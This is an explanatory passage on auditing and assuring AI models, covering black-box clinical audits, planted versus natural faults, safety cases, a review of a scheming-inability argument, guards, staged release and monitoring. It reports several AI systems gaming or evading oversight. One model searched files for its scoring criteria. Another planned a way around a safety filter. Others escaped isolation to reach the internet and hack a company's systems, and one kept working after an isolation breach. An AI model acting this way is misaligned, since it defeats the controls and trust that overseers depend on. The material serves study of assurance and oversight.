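Querying may reveal faults more easily in smaller models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability from 25 facts about stroke patients, and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only send invented patients to a model and see the predictions.

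Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. It missed the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

Astra also reported over a thousand other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance, which in most cases required the average effect to reach a minimum size. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, or true only for some patients. For the other 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, the program could not find the reported problem in the model.

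In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. But Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, so a hospital could not treat the top item as a proven fault. The hospital could use a program to check every report with further queries before a doctor reads any.

Access to the weights made little difference to how well Astra could approximate two of the neural networks with a simplified formula. Its formulas matched the networks' predictions with an R² of 0.951 when it had the weights and 0.947 when it did not, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison does not show whether the weights help in finding faults.

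*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier simulation, covers fault-finding. In all six runs where Astra could run calculations, it found a subgroup whose deaths were under-recorded in the training data, and seeing the weights gave it no advantage. When Astra had the weights but could not run calculations, its descriptions of networks with 3,457 weights became unreliable.

These models are unusually well suited to query-only audits because they have at most 25 inputs, each with a clear meaning, so an auditor can change one at a time. The planted subgroups also covered 6% to 13% of the stroke patients. A model that reads head scans has far more inputs, and a single pixel means little on its own. A language model's trigger could be any one of countless phrases. The results are therefore good evidence for query-only audits of risk calculators but weak evidence for such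 audits of chatbots.

### What internals have shown in real models

Developers have also used internals to find behaviour that nobody planted. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for transcripts in which features linked to concepts such as deception were unusually active, and people then reviewed the most worrying ones. In one, the model had searched the computer's files for the criteria used to score its work, and found them. The search was visible in the transcript, so the internal signal mainly helped reviewers choose which transcripts to read, which is still useful when there are far more than people can read.

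In another case from the same system card, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. The model wrote that the filter was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features linked to secrecy, evasion and policy violations became active as it wrote the plan, though the text mentioned none of these.

A different tool, which turns activations into sentences, indicated that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented the plan as a way around a check, but not as wrong. An assessor with only the feature readings could easily have concluded that the model was knowingly deceiving its user. Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of the model and warns that the sentence-writing tool can invent details.

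Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to meet a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Outputs alone can reveal the actions, but the internal evidence makes it less likely that they come from a simple misunderstanding, so clearer instructions may not be enough to stop them. As with the internal signs of evaluation awareness, these findings come from the developer, and outsiders without the same access cannot check them.

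### Using internals to choose the tests

Grey-box testing, in one common sense, uses a model's internal structure to choose tests but judges the model by its outputs. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed such a method for driverless freight trains, which need a network to recognise obstacles in camera images. They analyse the trained network mathematically to divide all possible images into classes, then use statistical tests based on these classes to estimate the remaining probability of error, with an upper confidence limit. They argue that an assessor needs this division to justify claiming that the tests covered the whole network.

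For example, suppose an analysis of the scan model showed that it processes scans of patients with metal implants very differently from all others, and that one urgent scan in 500 comes from such a patient. A random test of 299 urgent scans would have a 55% chance of including none of these. Once the network knows about the group, it can test more of these scans and reweight the result, as with small bleeds.

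This approach still requires a good sample and a good grader. An analysis of the network can show which groups of images it treats alike, but not how often each group occurs in use or whether the network's answers are right. Retraining can also change the groups, so the developer would have to repeat the analysis for each new version.

### Why a clean internal reading is not a pass

Interpretability, the study of what a model's internals represent and compute, does not yet provide an acceptance test. Current tools describe only part of what happens inside a large model, so they may find no sign of deception even when it is present. Barez and colleagues warn that one risk of using these methods for safety is false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding. They also describe sparse autoencoders, one of these tools, as unstable, because retraining one with different random numbers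 can produce different features.

Measurements of a model's internals also have no agreed pass mark. The hospital network can reject a scan model that misses more than 1% of urgent scans, but nobody has established how active a "deception" feature has to be before a model is unacceptable. Anthropic's monitoring flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a comparison set. That is a sensible way to choose which transcripts to read, but each feature would also flag about 1% of a harmless model's transcripts if they resembled the comparison set.

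An assessor needs to know how often a detector misses real faults before treating the absence of detections as evidence of safety. Even a detector that found all 24 planted faults in a test could still miss up to 12% of such faults, by the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence.

### Planted and natural faults

That 12% applies only to faults like the planted ones, and natural faults may be different. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on one narrow subject leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. They ran each model on unrelated web text before and after this training and compared its activations on the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent given these readings was over 30 times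 better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model.

Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the marks. A tool that examines the model's internals and does well on planted faults may therefore be detecting how researchers planted them, and could do worse on a fault that emerged gradually from varied training data. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the training, which an outside assessor may not have.

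Other features of these experiments may make the faults harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to disclose the behaviour, and Taylor and colleagues' opposing team tried to fool the auditors. Many natural faults, such as the scan model's reliance on a label, involve no concealment.

The clinical flaws were also easier to find because they were large and the instructions to Astra named the three kinds of problem to report. An assessor of a new model has no such list. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools under the same conditions, but they are not the probability of finding a natural fault. Even the comparisons may not hold for models trained differently, since the best tool in *AuditBench* depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

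### Which questions need which access

The evidence suggests matching the access to the question.

| Question | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| How often does the model fail on inputs like those in use? | Outputs, on a random sample of real inputs |
| Does it treat one group of people worse? | Outputs, with records of who the people were and what happened to them |
| Does it rely on a misleading cue? | Outputs, if the assessor can guess the cue and change it; training data or internals to suggest cues |
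| Has safety training hidden a dangerous ability without removing it? | Permission to train the model further |
| Did test questions or poisoned examples enter the training? | Training data |
| Does it behave well only because it recognises the test? | Paired tests, with internals to detect or suppress recognition |
| Did the supplier plant a trigger? | Evidence of how the supplier built the model |

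For very low failure rates, access to internals can also reduce the number of samples needed for an estimate, as importance sampling does. But most of the hospital network's questions about its scan model are in the first three rows. It can check the 1% limit from outputs alone, and the most useful extra evidence would probably be a list of where the training scans came from, which the developer can easily provide. A chatbot's developer faces more of the questions in the later rows, and an outside assessor with black-box access can answer few of them.

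Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether auditors who report "no hidden behaviour found" examined the training data and activations or only prompted the model for a week. Even full access gives an incomplete view. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that developers' own teams see the most of a model's internals, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

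## Combining the evidence and deciding on release

Engineers combine a miss rate, a calibration check and an audit of training records in a safety case, since no formula turns them into a single score. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a common format called Claims, Argument, Evidence. In this format, engineers start with one main claim and divide it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each. At every step, they must state why the evidence or the smaller claims justify the larger one.

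A doubt that would invalidate a step in the argument is called a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, such as records of patients the model missed. Others leave the evidence true but make it irrelevant, as when all the test scans came from a scanner the hospital has since replaced. The argument is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

### The argument for the scan model

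Suppose the hospital network ran the 913-scan plan, which allows four misses, and the scan model missed three urgent scans. The main claim is that over the next year the model will miss at most 1% of urgent scans and wrongly flag at most 10% of the others.

| Evidence | What it supports | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses in 913 urgent scans | A miss rate below about 0.85%, at 95% confidence | The test scans resemble next year's | A new scanner, or different patients |
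| 160 false alarms in 2,000 non-urgent scans | A false-alarm rate below about 9.1%, at 95% confidence | The cut-off for flagging a scan stays the same | Staff lower the cut-off after release |
| No further urgent cases in patients' later records | The test counted every miss | Patients sent home by mistake return to the network | Some go to other hospitals |
| The installed file is identical to the tested one | The results apply to the model in use | The software that prepares the images is also unchanged | An update to that software |

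An assessor who looks for defeaters in this apparent case for release sorts the results by scanner and finds the problem with the trauma centre's label. The model missed 1 of 822 urgent scans with the label and 2 of 91 without it. When the assessor blanks out the label and reruns all 913 scans, the model misses 18. The trauma centre is due to replace its scanner in the spring, and the new one prints no label.

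The network should then expect about 40 missed scans a year, twice its limit, so it should not release the model as planned. All the results in the table are still correct, but the 0.85% bound describes the scans the network used to have, and the assumption that next year's scans would resemble them was wrong.

A wrong assumption about grading could have had the same effect. If later records had shown two more urgent cases that both the radiologists and the model missed, the count would have been 5 misses in 915 scans, one more than the plan allows.

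### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, to cause such harm. By this reasoning, lacking either ability would be enough to make the model safe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both.

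Barrett and colleagues reviewed this argument as a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months. Each member first read the paper alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then checked each step of the argument, worked out how a model inside Google might cause severe harm, and wrote "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The team relied on published documents, except that DeepMind explained the intent of its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

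The reviewers found that several important terms lacked precise definitions. The paper did not specify how much damage counts as "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold, which included losses of over $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools and memory that staff might connect to it.

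The reviewers also questioned whether a model needs exceptional stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such damage. The reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. A misaligned model with permission to release updates might do the same. Their other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million through faulty software in 2012, is weaker because the loss was less than half of their own threshold for financial loss.

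The model may not need situational awareness either, because whoever writes its instructions might supply the information it would otherwise have to discover. If either ability is unnecessary, showing that the model lacks it proves little.

The tests were less varied than they appeared. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model that fully understood its situation but chose not to change the file would also get the same score as one that understood nothing. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests informative. One required the model to cover up its actions, and the other required it to word forbidden content so that a monitor would not catch it.

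The reviewers weighed such results by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability would fail the tests 95% of the time, while a model with it would fail 50% of the time, because it held back or because the tests were too narrow. An assessor who initially thought both cases equally likely would, after seeing the model fail, be only about 66% confident that it lacked the ability. The reviewers found numbers too subjective to publish and used verbal grades instead. They judged that the results gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show these abilities in the tests, and "weak" support to the claim that it lacked them in use.

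### Their case against relying on black-box tests

The reviewers argue that no set of behavioural tests could have been enough on its own. Systems that can cause severe harm typically must have failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, far below what testing alone can demonstrate. Tests for stealth stop being useful once a model is stealthy enough to pass them, and DeepMind gave no way to tell when a model had become that stealthy. A model used inside the company might also tamper with the software that runs the tests.

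The point about expiry seems the most serious problem for DeepMind's argument, since developers are working to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. The 10⁻⁹ figure is harder to apply. The reviewers give it without a unit, and in aviation it refers to one hour of flight and one kind of failure. DeepMind also claimed that the model was unable to scheme successfully, not that it would do so only rarely. If DeepMind had established that, nobody would need to measure a rate. But it tried to do so with 16 tests, which the model might have failed for other reasons.

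The reviewers also object that testing a model reveals nothing about the company that runs it. A good score does not show that managers will maintain the promised oversight when it becomes expensive, or that the next version will behave like the tested one.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its argument step by step and releasing the tests, which made this criticism possible. It argued from the model's inability, which is easier than proving that the model's aims were good. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including deliberate underperformance. The reviewers call the paper unusually explicit and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used it to decide on release or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. The paper was a useful first attempt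 as research, but it would have been too weak to justify releasing a model throughout Google.

### Whether reliability is enough without understanding

The reviewers assume that high-stakes decisions require some understanding of how a system works. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about this.

Alex John London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Doctors often have good evidence that a treatment works but only a poor theory of why. London argues that preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one could therefore harm patients. He would limit opaque models to the specific tasks on which they have been validated.

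Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) give a more general defence in *Grounds for Trust*, which concerns computer simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, holds that people can justifiably trust the result of a reliable process even if nobody can follow the process. They draw evidence of reliability from checks of the program and its results, robustness tests, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán has since applied the view to medical AI.

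The comparison with drugs is weakest where conditions change. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly. The scan model could become unreliable as soon as a hospital replaced a scanner, and nobody could predict that from its past record alone. Two of the reliabilists' four sources of evidence are also weaker for learned models, because these models have no full specification to check against and their record may restart with every update.

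This is compatible with the view of London, who asks for validation on the actual task. Regulators also approve drugs for particular conditions and keep collecting reports of side effects. But anyone who relies on a good record without understanding what produced it has to keep checking that the conditions under which it was achieved still hold.

Cynthia Rudin (2019) takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…*, arguing for models whose reasoning a person can follow. Rudin's best-known example is a model that uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used. Rudin also argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards must be wrong in some cases, since otherwise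 it would be the same as the model.

This argument is strong for tables of meaningful facts, such as a stroke patient's age and blood pressure. It is harder to apply to scans and language, where readable models may perform worse. If an opaque model missed 0.3% of the network's urgent scans and a readable one missed 1.5%, choosing the readable one would mean missing 24 more patients a year. Rudin's partial answer is to use image models that show which stored examples each part of a picture resembles. One of these might have revealed that the scan model was matching labels instead of bleeds. Rudin also proposes a milder rule, that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. That seems reasonable, and it makes developers responsible for looking for one. But a readable model still needs testing, because people can't learn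 how often it fails by reading it.

### Guards around an untrusted model

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Engineers would treat the model as an untrusted black box and check its outputs while it runs, without trying to establish much trust in the model itself. If the checking system also needs AI, simpler or different systems should check it in turn, ending with conventional software that engineers can fully assure. Robin Bloomfield also worked on the DeepMind review, so the review's similar conclusion about black-box tests is not independent support.

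Guards work well when checking an answer is easier than finding it. If a learned model plans deliveries for a thousand lorries, a short conventional program could confirm that no lorry is scheduled to be in two places at once. In the hospital, a program that cannot recognise a bleed could still read the scanner's serial number from each image file and send scans from any untested scanner straight to a radiologist.

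A guard that had to recognise bleeds would need AI, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept for perception in general. If the scan model misses 2% of urgent scans and a second model catches 90% of those misses, the combined miss rate is 0.2%. But if half of the misses are small bleeds, and the second model catches only 20% of these and 90% of the rest, the combined rate is 0.9%. The network would therefore have to measure how often both models miss the same scan. The second model would also add false alarms.

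General-purpose language models pose a further difficulty because nobody can fully specify a correct answer. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking the answers will probably involve more AI.

A capable model may also get past its guards. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a news site's account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components, and used it both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to reach the internet. A scan model cannot do this, but where a model can, its guard has to be tested against deliberate attack as well as accidental faults.

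These positions suit different decisions. The hospital network can accept a record of reliability because radiologists still read every scan, a 1% miss rate is measurable, and someone can watch for new scanners. If a single failure would be intolerable, no practical number of tests is enough, so the designers need either a safeguard they understand or a use where the model cannot do that much harm.

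### Narrowing the use or adding a check

When the evidence is too weak for full release, an assessor can approve a model for restricted use. The hospital network could limit the scan model to the trauma centre until the new scanner arrives. The model had one miss in 822 labelled scans there, which puts its miss rate below about 0.58% at 95% confidence, compared with about 6.8% at the other departments, where it had 2 misses in 91 scans.

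Because the assessor chose this group after seeing the results, the network should confirm the figure with new scans. The trauma centre takes about 150 urgent scans a month, so a zero-failure test would need about two months of scans. The restriction also has to be hard to ignore. The program that reads serial numbers could enforce it, whereas a line in the manual may not stop a busy department from switching the model on.

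The network could instead add a human check, such as a quick look at every unflagged scan that has no label. This takes staff time and helps only if the person checking is likely to notice what the model missed. Barrett and colleagues list reasons why human oversight of AI fails, including too many alerts, time pressure, and a tendency to trust the machine. An assessor should therefore test the human check as well as the model, for example by including scans already known to be urgent among those being checked.

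It would be better for the developer to retrain the scan model on images without the label, and for the network to then repeat the whole test.

### Releasing in stages

If the retrained model passes, the network could first run it silently for a month, recording its flags without changing the queue, so that its mistakes harm nobody. But silent running cannot show whether radiologists become slower to open unflagged scans, so the next stage is a month of live use at the trauma centre only.

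The centre takes about 150 urgent scans in that month. If the true miss rate there is 10%, the network should expect about 15 misses. It would notice the problem quickly, and far fewer patients would be affected than the 200 a year expected at that rate across the whole network. The trial is less sensitive to smaller faults. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 20% chance of seeing no more than one miss. A trouble-free trial can therefore rule out a very high miss rate, but it cannot replace the test of the 1% limit.

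AI companies also release models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers only | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
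| Public release | Outside users and their tasks | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, but it relies on alignment more as access widens, because a company cannot keep a public product in isolation. Bloomfield and Rushby consider aligning opaque models intractable, so they would presumably see this as relying on the weakest protection when exposure is greatest. OpenAI also tests a model's alignment and replays past coding sessions before staff use it. Before public release, it runs further tests, reviews the alerts from staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

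Insufficient evidence has delayed releases. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could satisfy its own safety standards. In the same month, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents.

OpenAI is also cautious about calling such documentation a safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training by reinforcement learning, but describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

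### Monitoring with alarm limits

Release changes the conditions that the tests assumed, so the assessor needs to know when the argument no longer holds. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government and outside experts. It divides monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the scan model.

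| Category | A question for the hospital network |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Has the miss rate changed? |
| Operations | Do flags arrive within minutes, even on busy nights? |
| Human factors | Do radiologists leave unflagged scans for longer than before? |
| Security | Could someone tamper with the images or the model? |
| Compliance | Does the use still match what the regulator allowed? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are patients better off overall? |

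The report found that good practice and tested methods are still at an early stage. Its open questions include how often to monitor and how much of the work to automate. The network therefore has to work out its own alarm limits.

The network takes about 167 urgent scans a month, and radiologists read them all, so it can count the model's misses. Suppose the retrained model misses 0.3% of urgent scans and the network investigates whenever it sees three or more misses in a month. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1.4% of months, or about once in six years. If the miss rate rose to 2%, there would be a 65% chance of an investigation in the first month and an 88% chance of one within two months. A threshold of two misses would catch the change sooner but would trigger an investigation by chance about once a year.

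Changes in the inputs are faster to detect than changes in the miss rate. The program that reads serial numbers would detect a new scanner on its first day, before the model had missed anyone. The network should monitor every assumption in its argument, which here includes the mix of patients, the cut-off and the software version.

A chatbot's developer rarely learns afterwards what the right answer was, so its alarms depend on graders and are subject to the grading errors described earlier. OpenAI says it monitors its most capable models in nearly all uses. After release, AI agents and people also look for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows.

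An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now pauses such work automatically. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and output from its frontier research models stops if the stopping system fails.

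### Withdrawing the model

The conditions for withdrawing a model are easier to set before release, when nobody yet depends on it. The hospital network could write down that it will switch the model off after two alarms in a row, or after six misses in any month, and switch it on again only after a new test. It should also name the person who decides, preferably someone whose budget or reputation does not depend on the model.

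OpenAI decides for itself whether to release a model. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

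Withdrawing a model also requires a working alternative. OpenAI could undo the flattering GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the previous version. The hospital network can return to its old queue, but after two years of flags, radiologists may have become slower at spotting urgent scans without them. As a precaution, the network could turn the flags off for a few shifts each month and measure how long urgent patients wait.
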